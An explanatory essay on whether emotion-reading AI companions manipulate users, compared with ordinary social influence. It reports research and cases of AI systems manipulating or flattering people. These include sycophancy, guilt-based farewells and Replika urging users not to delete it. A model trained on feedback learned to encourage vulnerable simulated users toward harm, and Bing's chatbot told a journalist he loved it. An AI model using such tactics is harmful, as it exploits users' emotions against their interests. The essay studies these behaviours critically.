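# Can AI That Reads and Adapts to Our Emotions Manipulate Us? How It Compares with Ordinary Social Influence

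## Emotion-reading AI and the words for influence

An AI companion is a chatbot offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are apps built for this, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. An emotion-reading system is software that infers a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or body signals, though the inference may be wrong. A companion with this ability can adjust its next reply to the mood it infers. Critics say this makes manipulation easy. Others reply that friends, partners and parents also read moods and constantly influence one another, and that influence is not wrong in itself. Much of the disagreement is about what the software does and what people mean by "manipulation".

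### From signal to reply

Picard's *Affective Computing*, a 1990s technical report from the MIT Media Laboratory, gave the field its name and listed the signals a computer might use to read emotion. Face and voice come first, followed by heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, skin conductance, temperature and pupil dilation. Text carries emotion too. Picard pointed out that people can't observe another person's emotional state directly, so they have to guess at it from how it is expressed, and a computer has to do the same.

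The report also sketched how a machine could make the guess. In its model, a person is at any moment in one of a few hidden states, such as interest, distress or joy. Each state makes certain observations more likely, as joy might make a rise in pitch more likely, and each has some probability of giving way to another. An algorithm can then work out which sequence of states best explains a series of observations. But one signal can have many causes. Climbing stairs can raise a person's heart rate, and so can a quarrel, so the machine needs context. Picard also expected it to do better when trained on one individual than on people in general.

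A companion built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation, doesn't need such a table of states. The user's words may be enough for the model to infer their mood, and the same model can write the reply. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) added body signals to a chatbot of this type and documented each step. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Software calculated how much their heart rate and pupil size varied between the appearance of the chatbot's message and the sending of their reply. It then passed these figures, along with each person's resting averages, to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The model had written instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone, and adapt without mentioning the signals.

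A preliminary test compared replies written with and without the signals and the instruction to use them. When the model had both, judges saw adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements. With the instruction alone the count fell to 38, and with the signals alone to 7. In this set-up, heartbeat data had almost no effect unless a designer told the model to use it. The judges were assessing whether the replies had changed, and Wei and colleagues note that this does not make the inferred emotions accurate. They deliberately kept the sensing hidden to study its effects, whereas Picard had recommended that a computer that reads emotions show the user what it is reading.

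### From ELIZA to companion apps

People confided in computers long before computers could infer a mood. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in the user's sentence, splitting the sentence around it and fitting the pieces into a stock reply. "I am" followed by any words could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. The program had no model of sadness, yet it expressed sympathy when a user typed that her boyfriend found her depressed. Weizenbaum thought speakers feel understood because they credit the other party with knowledge and insight it may not have. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, retell the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew what it was, but still asked him to leave the room after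 she had exchanged a few lines with it.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle, a colleague at MIT, was at first unworried, since she saw people talking to ELIZA "as if" it were a person, much as they might write in a diary. She reconsidered that view in *Diary* (Turkle, 2006), an essay for the London Review of Books, after years of watching people with toys and robots that called for care. The Tamagotchi, a craze of the 1997 holiday season in the United States, was a creature on a tiny screen inside a plastic egg. Its owner had to feed, clean and amuse it, and it died if neglected. Turkle argued that such objects press "Darwinian" buttons, cues like eye contact that lead people to respond as though they were in a relationship. In a nursing home near Boston, a woman whose son had broken off contact with her stroked a robot seal called Paro and consoled it for being sad, although Turkle wrote that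 it understood nothing.

The Tamagotchi could not read its owner's mood, but people became attached to it because it displayed needs. Some of the appeal of modern companion apps may therefore have little to do with emotion reading, which matters when estimating what emotion reading adds. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) traces a line from the Tamagotchi to today's companion apps, which use language models to offer conversation, emotional support and intimacy. These apps can respond to the user's feelings while also displaying feelings of their own.

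Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) covers chatbots of any sort, and the share using them is up from a third in 2024. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults and found that 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, asked about purposes rather than apps. It found that 27% of US adults online had recently used a chatbot for something social, emotional or personal. This measure is generous because it includes amusing oneself, which 66% of the group had done, while 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely. But 31% of the group considered their chatbot a friend. Only 8% had used Character.AI, compared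 with 83% who had used ChatGPT, so much of this companionship probably takes place on general assistants.

The figures for young people are higher and vary just as widely. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (The Star, 2025) reports an earlier survey in which nearly three in four American teenagers had used AI companions.

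### Lena's evening, and three ways of adapting

In an invented case, Lena has used an AI companion for some months. One evening she tells it that she is leaving to see an old friend, Ana, and the system infers from her voice that she is feeling low. It might give one of four replies. Reply A gives her a reason to go: "You told me seeing Ana usually helps." Reply B only comforts her. Reply C uses guilt: "I'll be alone all evening if you go." Reply D is "Stay a bit, you sound worn out." Nobody at the company chose that sentence, but the company's product tests favoured replies like it because they lengthened sessions among users in a similar mood.

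Software can adapt to Lena within a conversation, across sessions, or as one of many users. Within a conversation, it detects flatness in her voice and adjusts its next sentence, much as Wei and colleagues' chatbot adjusted from turn to turn.

A system needs memory to adapt across sessions. Reply A, for example, depends on some record that Lena had talked about Ana before. Kirk and colleagues think this memory changes how the exchange feels. A system that recalls earlier talks gives the user a sense of continuity, and the familiarity that builds up makes it harder to replace. As each side's contributions shape the other's, the user may also come to feel that the two depend on each other. When Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2025, most chatbots still started each session with little memory of the user. They expected closer personalisation to make people more likely to see a series of chats as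 a relationship.

Reply D comes from adaptation across all users. A developer gathers ratings or session lengths from many people, then trains the model towards the replies that score well, or compares two versions of the product and keeps the one that performs better. The result suits people like Lena, even though nobody has studied her. If she erased everything the companion has stored about her, the tendency would remain, because it sits in the model or in the product's settings. She also couldn't detect it from her own conversations, because she sees one reply at a time and none of the alternatives that were rejected.

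### Two senses of pleasing

The approval signal is whatever a developer trains or tunes a system to raise, such as ratings, session length or return visits. Lena's considered interests are what she would endorse on reflection, as opposed to what pleases her at the moment. For example, she may be glad she went out even if she wanted to stay on the sofa at seven o'clock. "The system learns to please her" can mean that it learns to win her approval now or that it learns to serve her considered interests.

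The same reply can often please users and meet their needs. Picard imagined software that would learn what would "best please the user while meeting his or her needs", and gave the example of a computer piano teacher that notices a pupil's frustration, slows the lesson down and offers encouragement. The pupil enjoys the lesson more and learns more. This is attunement, which means noticing another's emotional state and responding to it, as good friends and carers do.

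The two senses differ when approval is easier to win by other means. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse, is the familiar example. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% said that it at times wants to keep them talking. These are users' impressions and don't measure what the software does, but they suggest that a fair number of people sense a difference between being pleased and being well served, and keep using the product anyway.

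A person's considered interests can also change. Kirk and colleagues object that much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values, has treated a user's preferences as fixed in advance, when they can shift through the interaction. If months of pleasant evenings with an AI companion have left Lena less keen on other people's company, the companion has helped shape what she would endorse on reflection.

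### Persuasion, coercion, nudges and manipulation

Social influence is the broadest term. It covers any effect, intended or not, that one party has on another's beliefs, feelings or conduct, so each of the four replies counts if it affects Lena at all. Rational persuasion is influence by giving a person reasons and evidence to weigh. Reply A comes closest, since it reminds Lena of her own experience and lets her weigh it. Coercion is influence by force, or by threats so strong that a person has no reasonable alternative. Nothing in Lena's case comes close to coercion, because she can put down the phone and go.

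Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use the word "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone builds into a decision to get people to choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level and a surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate instead of the equally true 10% fatality rate. Some nudges only make information clearer. Others rely on habits of mind that have a doubtful connection to reasoning, and philosophers disagree about which of these nudges are manipulative.

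Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually consider suspect, but its exact definition is disputed. The encyclopedia entry illustrates it with examples of what Irving might do to make Tonya drop her plan after reasoning with her has failed. He might charm her, nag her, exaggerate the drawbacks, make her doubt her own judgement, or make her feel guilty. Reply C is an everyday guilt trip of this kind. Inducing guilt might not be manipulative if Tonya were planning something seriously immoral, but that exception doesn't apply to Reply C, because Lena is planning to see a friend.

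A theory of manipulation has to answer what the entry calls the identification question and the evaluation question. The first is which influences are manipulative. The second is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is wrong. The answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. If someone defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, they must conclude that Reply B, which merely comforts a tired woman, wrongs her. Few people would accept that, so either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong has to change.

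The evaluation question is easier to answer if we separate process harm, the wrong in how a person is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that results. Reply A might lead Lena into a miserable quarrel with Ana, but it would still have treated her as someone able to weigh a reason. Reply C might keep her at home on a night when she badly needed rest. Anyone who still objects to Reply C is objecting to the process, and is probably concerned about Lena's autonomy, her capacity to decide and act on her own values and reasons.

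Reply D doesn't fit any of these terms well. It mentions Lena's tiredness, which may be real and relevant, and it is gentler than the guilt trip. It is not a nudge in Sunstein and Thaler's sense, because the company's tests were aimed at longer sessions rather than better choices for Lena. It is harder to say whether anyone influenced her deliberately, since people at the company chose the test and what it rewarded but never the words. Picard's own definitions differ on whether the influence must be deliberate. The technical report described affective computing as computing that relates to, arises from or "influences" emotions. The book that followed, *Affective Computing* (1997), changed the last term to "deliberately influences".

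## The case that AI companions could manipulate people easily

The worry about AI companions combines several claims, and any one of them could be false while the rest are true. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI companion has continuous access to a person's emotional state.
2. It can find out by trial what moves that particular person.
3. People respond to social cues even when they know that a machine produces them.
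4. Attachment to the companion lowers a person's guard.
5. The companion's approval signal can part from the person's considered interests.

The conclusion is that a companion tuned to raise its approval signal could easily lead people to do things they would reject on reflection. If people's approval always matched their considered interests, the other premises would describe a very attentive friend. The means of influence matter too, since Reply A would be rational persuasion however much the companion knew about Lena's mood. The companion would be manipulating her only if it influenced her through her feelings or attachment in a way that doesn't depend on good reasons.

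### Finding what moves a person

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that digital technology is unusually well suited to manipulation, which it defines as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The paper is mainly about advertising. Constant data collection, it says, exposes these weaknesses, including a person's particular fears and money troubles. Apps can then adapt in real time to exploit them, and keep learning from how the person responds. People also stop noticing technology they use every day, which helps hide its influence.

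They give an example of emotion reading from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents. According to the documents, the company could work out from teenagers' posts and pictures when they felt anxious, useless or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers, but it didn't deny that it could.

An AI companion is better placed than an advertiser to manipulate people, because users tell it how they feel and react to each of its messages. Users are less likely to stop noticing the companion, since talking to it is the point of the app, but they do lose sight of the company's testing, as with Reply D.

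A companion that works only through text doesn't have "continuous access" to Lena, because it learns nothing about her while she is out with Ana. A wearable sensor would come closer. In either case, the system's inferences have to be accurate enough to be useful. Researchers could test this by comparing the inferences, over several weeks, with what people say they felt at the time.

To learn what moves a particular person, a companion needs feedback that shows which replies worked. People also have to differ enough for this to help. If the same flattery worked on everyone, knowing the individual user would add little. A good test would compare a companion that adapts to each user with one that gives everyone the replies that work best on average.

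In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. Some of these users had background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on a chatbot therapist, and they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a wish to take drugs. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with the others. Training can therefore teach a model to target a vulnerable minority if its members reveal themselves in conversation and reward bad advice. The simulation doesn't show how many real users do both, because another language model supplied the ratings.

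### Social cues and attachment

Kirk and colleagues support their claim about social cues with a theory that treats computers as social actors. According to this theory, people respond socially to a technology if it gives social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and also seems to be the source of what it says. A phone carries other people's words, so its owner may use it for hours a day without seeing it as a friend. Experiments in the 1990s found that people preferred computers that flattered them and matched their personality. Kirk and colleagues add that a perceived relationship can affect users even if they don't mistake the machine for a human or believe that it cares about them.

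The premise would fail if people stopped responding to a companion socially once they knew it was software. Researchers could test this by reminding some users, clearly and often, that they are talking to software, and seeing whether the companion's influence shrinks. They could also vary how human the chatbot seems, as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) did in an experiment with hypothetical conflicts between people. Participants placed more moral trust in a more human-like chatbot, but there was no clear effect on whether they wanted to use it again or would try to repair the conflict. Social cues may therefore matter less than what the chatbot tells people, at least in a brief encounter.

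Attachment takes longer to develop. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly, and randomly assigned people to different versions. Versions that sought a relationship left people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than versions that avoided one. They also increased people's reliance on the model, which included acting on its advice, by nearly 3 points.

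The trial is good evidence that a companion's manner can cause attachment, but only weak evidence that attachment lowers people's guard, because the effect on reliance was small and acting on advice may be sensible. Kirk and colleagues' earlier essay cites research showing that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, but that research was about advice from humans. The trial also casts some doubt on the claim about adapting to individuals, because giving the model a memory of earlier chats made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found it. However, a memory is a much cruder tool than a system that tests what moves each user.

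*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would make some users more attached, for example through personalisation or an exchange of confidences, then see whether a companion that acts distressed keeps these users talking longer than it keeps others. The proposal distinguishes a user's wish to be comforted from the wish to comfort someone else. Reply C, "I'll be alone all evening if you go", appeals to Lena's wish to look after someone, so it could work even when she needs no comfort herself.

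### Social reward hacking

When what a user approves of differs from what they would want on reflection, an AI can engage in what Kirk and colleagues call "social reward hacking". It uses social and relational cues to shape the user's preferences and perceptions, putting short-term rewards in its objective ahead of the user's long-term psychological well-being. Those rewards might be longer conversations, higher ratings or more personal information.

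The term adapts the older AI safety concept of reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A companion could similarly earn approval by deepening a need it then satisfies. Kirk and colleagues give flattery as one example, since it wins approval but can distort how people see themselves. Another is using emotion to stop people leaving. Replika chatbots have urged users not to delete the app, and even without this pressure, a strong bond can make leaving painful. Users of companion apps have reported distress during routine maintenance and grief when a service closed.

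These examples are part of a broader proposal that Kirk and colleagues call socioaffective alignment. Developers would have to account for how a relationship with an AI changes the user, including the user's judgement of the AI. A high rating from the user therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the AI serves them well. Kirk and colleagues identify three conflicts that a companion can create or worsen within one person: between pleasure now and growth later, between the user's own choices and choices the companion has shaped, and between the companion's company and other people's. They think a well-built companion could also use its influence to help users become more like the people they want to be, for instance by offering evidence-based health advice to those who ask for it.

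Users' approval can be a poor guide to whether a chatbot is serving them well. In the *Sycophantic AI* experiment, agreement from the chatbot raised participants' ratings of its replies and their wish to return, but made them less willing to repair the conflict, though some conflicts may not be worth repairing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions than to the average conversation.

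A stronger test would measure what people endorse after some time has passed. In the four-week trial, the relationship-seeking versions began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them. By the twentieth session, the lead had fallen to 4 points, and users had gained no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. A developer who relied on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would keep liking these versions.

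### From traits to harms

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces each of several features of AI companions back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. The paper counts a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. A companion that does good overall can therefore still count as harmful if a better design would have done more good or less damage.

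Four traits are discussed in detail: the relationship has no natural end, the company may withdraw the product, the companion may act anxious about being left, and it may make users feel they have to protect it. Fourteen others, including sycophancy and persuasiveness, are discussed briefly.

Anxious behaviour is the trait closest to Reply C. Knox and colleagues suggest that it could come from training a companion to keep people engaged, from jealous lovers in the text the model learned from, or from designers who want a believable character. Some users also choose possessive characters. A user might then see less of other people to avoid upsetting the companion, which would reduce their autonomy and weaken their human relationships. Knox and colleagues give the example of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose that he wasn't happily married and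 was really in love with it. They suggest that a better companion would tell the user to enjoy the evening with friends.

They also point out that displaying feelings one doesn't have is tiring, which limits how long most people can do it. Software doesn't tire, so a companion could keep up any emotional display that proved effective.

Knox and colleagues present these causal links as hypotheses for others to test. Some of the links don't involve manipulation. When a company shuts down a companion, users may grieve even if nobody tried to influence them, so evidence of harm from companions isn't necessarily evidence of manipulation.

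### Three versions of the worry

In one version, the company designs the manipulation. Someone might write Reply C, or tell the model to make users feel guilty about leaving. Companies do design for attachment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes an app called Nika AI in which, after more than fifty exchanges, the companion writes a journal entry describing its feelings about the conversation. A feature like this may encourage attachment without exploiting it. The best evidence of a design to manipulate would be internal documents and product tests. Comparing apps also helps. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the app Flourish showed none of the manipulative farewells found in other companions, and concludes that such manipulation is a design choice. The comparison shows that a company can avoid these farewells, but a company whose app uses them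 may not have chosen them.

In another version, a third party exploits a bond that already exists. Lena's companion might start recommending a sponsor's sleeping pills, or a candidate for mayor. The same overview mentions a companion app where users had formed romantic attachments and the bot was sometimes used to sell services or collect personal data. Romance fraud shows how much money people can lose through such a bond. Kirk and colleagues cite City of London Police figures of £94.7 million in reported losses in a year. Knox and colleagues add that whoever controls a popular companion could push many people in the same direction at once. An investigator would need to find the payment or instruction behind the recommendations, then check whether users' purchases or opinions had changed.

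Manipulation could also emerge from training or product testing without anyone intending it, as Reply D did. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when it is unintended, because people can at least recognise a scammer and take precautions. Comparing a model's behaviour before and after training can reveal the change, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation would exclude such cases because it requires someone to intend the influence.

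### "Could", "does" and "easily"

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could manipulate people, using nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money into a risky fund, while a comparison group read cards that favoured one side. Talking to the model changed more minds than reading the cards did on policy and finance, but the results on health were weaker and more mixed. However, the studies counted any change of mind, including changes produced by good arguments, and they didn't cover companionship or romance.

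Finding out whether companions do manipulate people requires studying ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues used an automated system to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, which would still mean about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, and rates were generally higher among users who showed more attachment. But many of these users had asked for the validation they received, and Claude isn't sold as a companion, so these figures don't measure how often companions manipulate people.

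Proving that an AI companion had manipulated a user wouldn't settle whether the user had lost autonomy. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always harms autonomy, even when it helps a person towards their own goals. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, objects that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test for a loss of autonomy separately.

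"Easily" could mean that a manipulative system takes little work to build, or that people offer it little resistance. Building one was easy in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. People may be harder to influence. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics and 8.8% when it was given only the goal, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, so a line like Reply C might put Lena off.

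## The case that all relationships shape us

Much of what critics fear from AI companions also happens between people. Ana, for example, has learned over the years what cheers her friend Lena up and what makes her stubborn. Lena responds to Ana's tone of voice and, because she is fond of Ana, takes her advice more readily than a stranger's. Hardly anyone would say that Ana has wronged her. The counter-argument holds that friendship partly consists of such influence and that nobody would learn to choose for themselves without it. Some philosophers add that even manipulation can have a place in a good life.

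### How friends shape each other

In *Friendship and the Self* (1998), the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argued that close friends let each other direct and interpret them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* entry illustrates direction with someone who has no interest in opera but goes because a friend suggests it, catches the friend's enthusiasm and acquires the taste. Interpretation concerns how people see themselves. If a friend admires a person's tenacity, which the person had never noticed, or laughs at their excessive concern for fairness, the person may come to see themselves differently and perhaps change. Cocking and Kennett were partly opposing the idea, associated with Aristotle, that a friend is a mirror in which we see our own character, which they thought made the friend too passive.

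Baltzly and Kennett extend the account to lovers in *Intimate Relations*. They call the process "drawing", after M. C. Escher's picture of two hands that draw each other. On their view, someone who goes bowling on a friend's whim needs no reason beyond the friendship. A person who routinely checked whether such outings were in her interest, or morally required, would not be acting as a friend should.

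This makes it hard to condemn all influence other than rational persuasion. If Ana invites Lena to the opera without offering evidence that Lena will enjoy it, Lena may go out of affection. Baltzly and Kennett would say that their friendship still gives Lena a good reason to go. Affection between friends can therefore provide reasons to act, though it can also bypass them.

Many close friends don't seem to change each other much. Baltzly and Kennett imagine Dan and Bill, who have played pool on Thursdays for years and leave each other's tastes alone. They answer that drawing is most intense early in a friendship and then settles. Dan and Bill remain close friends as long as each would still respond if the other's life changed, for instance if Dan became depressed. This makes the theory hard to test, because it allows for friendships in which nobody can see any shaping. But the counter-argument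 depends only on the weaker claim that friends often shape each other without doing wrong.

The *Friendship* entry raises a more serious difficulty. If Lena accepted whatever Ana suggested, she would be handing over her autonomy, and Cocking and Kennett surely don't mean that. People choose which of their friends' suggestions and opinions to accept and which to resist. The openness that makes friendship valuable therefore seems to include an ability to say no.

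### Autonomy that other people help to form

Relational accounts of autonomy hold that people develop the capacity to choose for themselves through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, and continue to depend on others to sustain it. Proponents include the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky and the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000). A critic might say friendship is safe because Lena enters it with her own values and judges Ana's suggestions by them, but on these accounts she also needed other people's influence to become able to judge for herself. Influence from others therefore can't be the opposite of autonomy, because autonomy couldn't exist without it.

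Baltzly and Kennett also assume that relationships help make people who they are. They infer that what is good for a person remains partly open, and give the example of Jim and Tammy, a conservative Christian couple. Jim thinks it somewhat wrong for a mother to work outside the home, and Tammy wants a part-time job. If he loves her, he will very likely come to read Scripture differently. Jim would now regard that change as a moral danger, but afterward he would probably say he had learned something.

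If a companion changed Lena's considered interests, her later approval could be as sincere as Jim's. Critics would therefore need a way to tell growth from distortion without simply favouring the earlier self.

Baltzly and Kennett accept that common human needs limit how far one person's good can differ from another's. They also deny that a relationship is love if only one party does the moulding, as with Humbert Humbert and the girl he preys on in Nabokov's *Lolita*. A relationship with an AI companion may fail that condition too. The relational view treats the capacity to choose as something relationships build, which implies that a bad relationship can damage it. Many relational theorists have been concerned with this damage, especially the effects of an oppressive upbringing.

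### Sarah Buss on manipulation and choice

In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that when we have a duty not to manipulate or deceive someone, the duty has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. She is disputing the usual explanation of why manipulation is wrong, not claiming that it is always acceptable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation presents her argument in two parts. The first is that manipulators typically rely on their targets to choose. If Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about her plan, he influences her decision, but she still makes it, and he succeeds only if she decides to drop the plan.

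In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) present the corresponding argument about deception before criticising it. Under this argument, a person acts autonomously if he makes the choice he sees as justified in his circumstances. He can do this even when someone has deceived him, so deception doesn't undermine autonomy. Martin and Strudler concede that the argument has some force. Columbus sailed west partly because he falsely believed he might reach India, yet the decision was his own. If false beliefs in general leave a person's autonomy intact, it isn't obvious why a false belief should destroy it just because somebody else planted it.

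The second part of the case is that an autonomous person need not refuse to be a target of manipulation. Sarah Buss says that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and may have to cultivate, by methods that count as manipulation. Martin and Strudler agree with her about courtship. Lovers hide their weaknesses and pretend to be less interested than they are, and a suitor who told the whole truth about himself at the start would be rejected. Someone who values making her own choices could still want to be courted in this way.

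Reply C, "I'll be alone all evening if you go", leaves Lena free to go. On Sarah Buss's view, the guilt trip hasn't taken away Lena's autonomy, so anyone who condemns it needs another reason.

### Manipulation as a "social lubricant"

Cohen (2025) defends manipulation more broadly, arguing in a book that it is often morally bad but not inherently so. A later article, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues for this in two stages. Cohen first denies that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, which would mean that it always counts against an act to some degree, even when other considerations outweigh it. If it were pro tanto wrong, some feature would have to make every case wrong. The obvious candidates are deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, but Cohen argues that none of them is present in every case.

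Cohen then considers whether manipulation might be bad in itself even when it isn't wrong. He argues against this view, saying that manipulation acts as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another when rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. For example, someone might use non-rational means to calm another person's insecurities so that the two can talk comfortably. A chapter of the book, *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, adds that manipulation is often essential to politeness and to protecting privacy. A host who keeps steering the conversation away from a guest's divorce influences everyone at the table without telling them why, and the guest is probably grateful.

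Cohen's conclusion depends partly on how much he counts as manipulation. He includes many harmless influences that other philosophers would call tact, and the more of these a definition includes, the less plausible it is that manipulation is bad in itself. The encyclopedia's entry points out that a broad definition still doesn't explain what makes the wrongful cases wrong. Being indispensable also doesn't always make something good. Chemotherapy is indispensable to some patients, but its side effects are still bad. Cohen's case is strongest where there is nothing to regret. The host, for example, could hardly have served the guest better by arguing openly for a change of subject. Reply B, which only comforts Lena, resembles such cases much more than Reply C does.

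### What couples report doing

*Tactics of Manipulation* (Buss, Gomes and colleagues, 1987) measured how people try to get their way with a romantic partner. The lead author is the psychologist David Buss, not Sarah Buss. The researchers asked 67 students what they did to get a partner to do something or stop doing something, and reduced the answers to a list of 35 acts. Then each person in 59 student couples who had been dating for at least six months rated how likely they and their partner were to use each act, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (extremely likely).

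The acts fell into six groups. These are people's average ratings of themselves, which were close to their partners' ratings of them:

| Tactic | Typical acts | To get a partner to do something | To get a partner to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Explaining why, pointing out benefits | 5.31 | 5.28 |
| Charm | Paying compliments, acting charming | 3.13 | 2.51 |
| Regression | Pouting, sulking | 2.17 | 2.39 |
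| Coercion | Demanding, yelling, threatening | 1.81 | 2.40 |
| Silent treatment | Ignoring the partner until they give in | 1.79 | 2.04 |
| Debasement | Acting humble, lowering oneself | 1.44 | 1.42 |

Buss and colleagues use "manipulation" for any intentional influence, with no suggestion of bad intent, which is why giving reasons can top their list of tactics. Their "coercion" also includes criticism and swearing, not just force or serious threats. The study therefore doesn't show that couples constantly manipulate each other in the ordinary sense. The couples said they mostly explained what they wanted. They were less likely to use charm, and even less likely to sulk or shout.

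People who used more of these tactics were more likely to have partners who used more of them, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.41 depending on whose ratings the researchers used. This supports the view that partners shape each other. However, interviewers who hadn't seen the ratings tended to judge that couples who used the tactics heavily were less well matched, and they thought couples who used more coercion or debasement were more likely to break up. Even giving reasons was associated with a poorer match, so some of these couples may have had more to disagree about.

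The ratings describe what students thought they were likely to do, which may differ from what they did. Partners agreed only modestly about how much each used a given tactic. Buss and colleagues note that people may be best at noticing a tactic when it doesn't work, in which case a survey like this could miss the most effective kinds of influence.

Later research found worse behaviour. *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992) looked at friends and parents as well as mates, and one of the twelve tactics it identified combined threats, lies and violence. Buss and Shackelford (1997), in *From Vigilance to Violence*, studied 214 married people and 19 ways of holding on to a spouse, which ranged from keeping watch on them to violence. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observes that many of the wrongs ordinarily decent people commonly do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation.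 A defender of AI companions therefore can't excuse a guilt trip just by pointing out that people do the same to their partners.

### Why attunement can't by itself be the wrong

The counter-argument is more persuasive about attunement. People value a listener who notices that they sound low and responds to it, and a friend who didn't would be a worse friend. Almost nobody believes that Ana wrongs Lena every time she softens her voice to suit Lena's mood, so reading a person's mood and adapting to it can't be wrong in itself. Whatever is wrong with Reply C or Reply D must involve something more, such as how the reply affects Lena or what purpose it serves.

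Critics can accept this, because access to a person's emotions is only one premise of their argument. Attunement can contribute to a wrong without being wrong in itself. Knowing that a neighbour is away on holiday is harmless, but a burglar can use the information. Similarly, Reply D, "Stay a bit, you sound worn out", may work better because Lena really is tired.

### From "unavoidable" to "acceptable"

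Some defenders of influence reason that since people can't avoid influencing one another, doing it deliberately isn't wrong. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation discusses this reasoning in connection with nudges. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so it may seem odd to object if the manager chooses it deliberately. The same reasoning could apply to companions, since every reply to a sad message has some tone, and even a flat tone affects the reader.

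The entry answers with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones is on his way to a job interview, and the car is so full that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did. In the same way, being unable to escape all unintended non-rational influence doesn't by itself make it legitimate to use such influence intentionally.

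The story doesn't show that deliberate influence is always wrong. Jones harms his rival, whereas the manager who puts fruit at eye level may be doing customers a favour. If Jones had to lean on somebody and did it in a way that gave an elderly passenger more room, few people would object. They can't fairly blame him for contact he couldn't avoid, but they can still object to where he pushed and why. Likewise, the company behind Lena's companion couldn't have built one whose replies had no effect on tired users, but it could have chosen between those replies by some measure other than session length.

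### Does manipulation leave autonomy intact?

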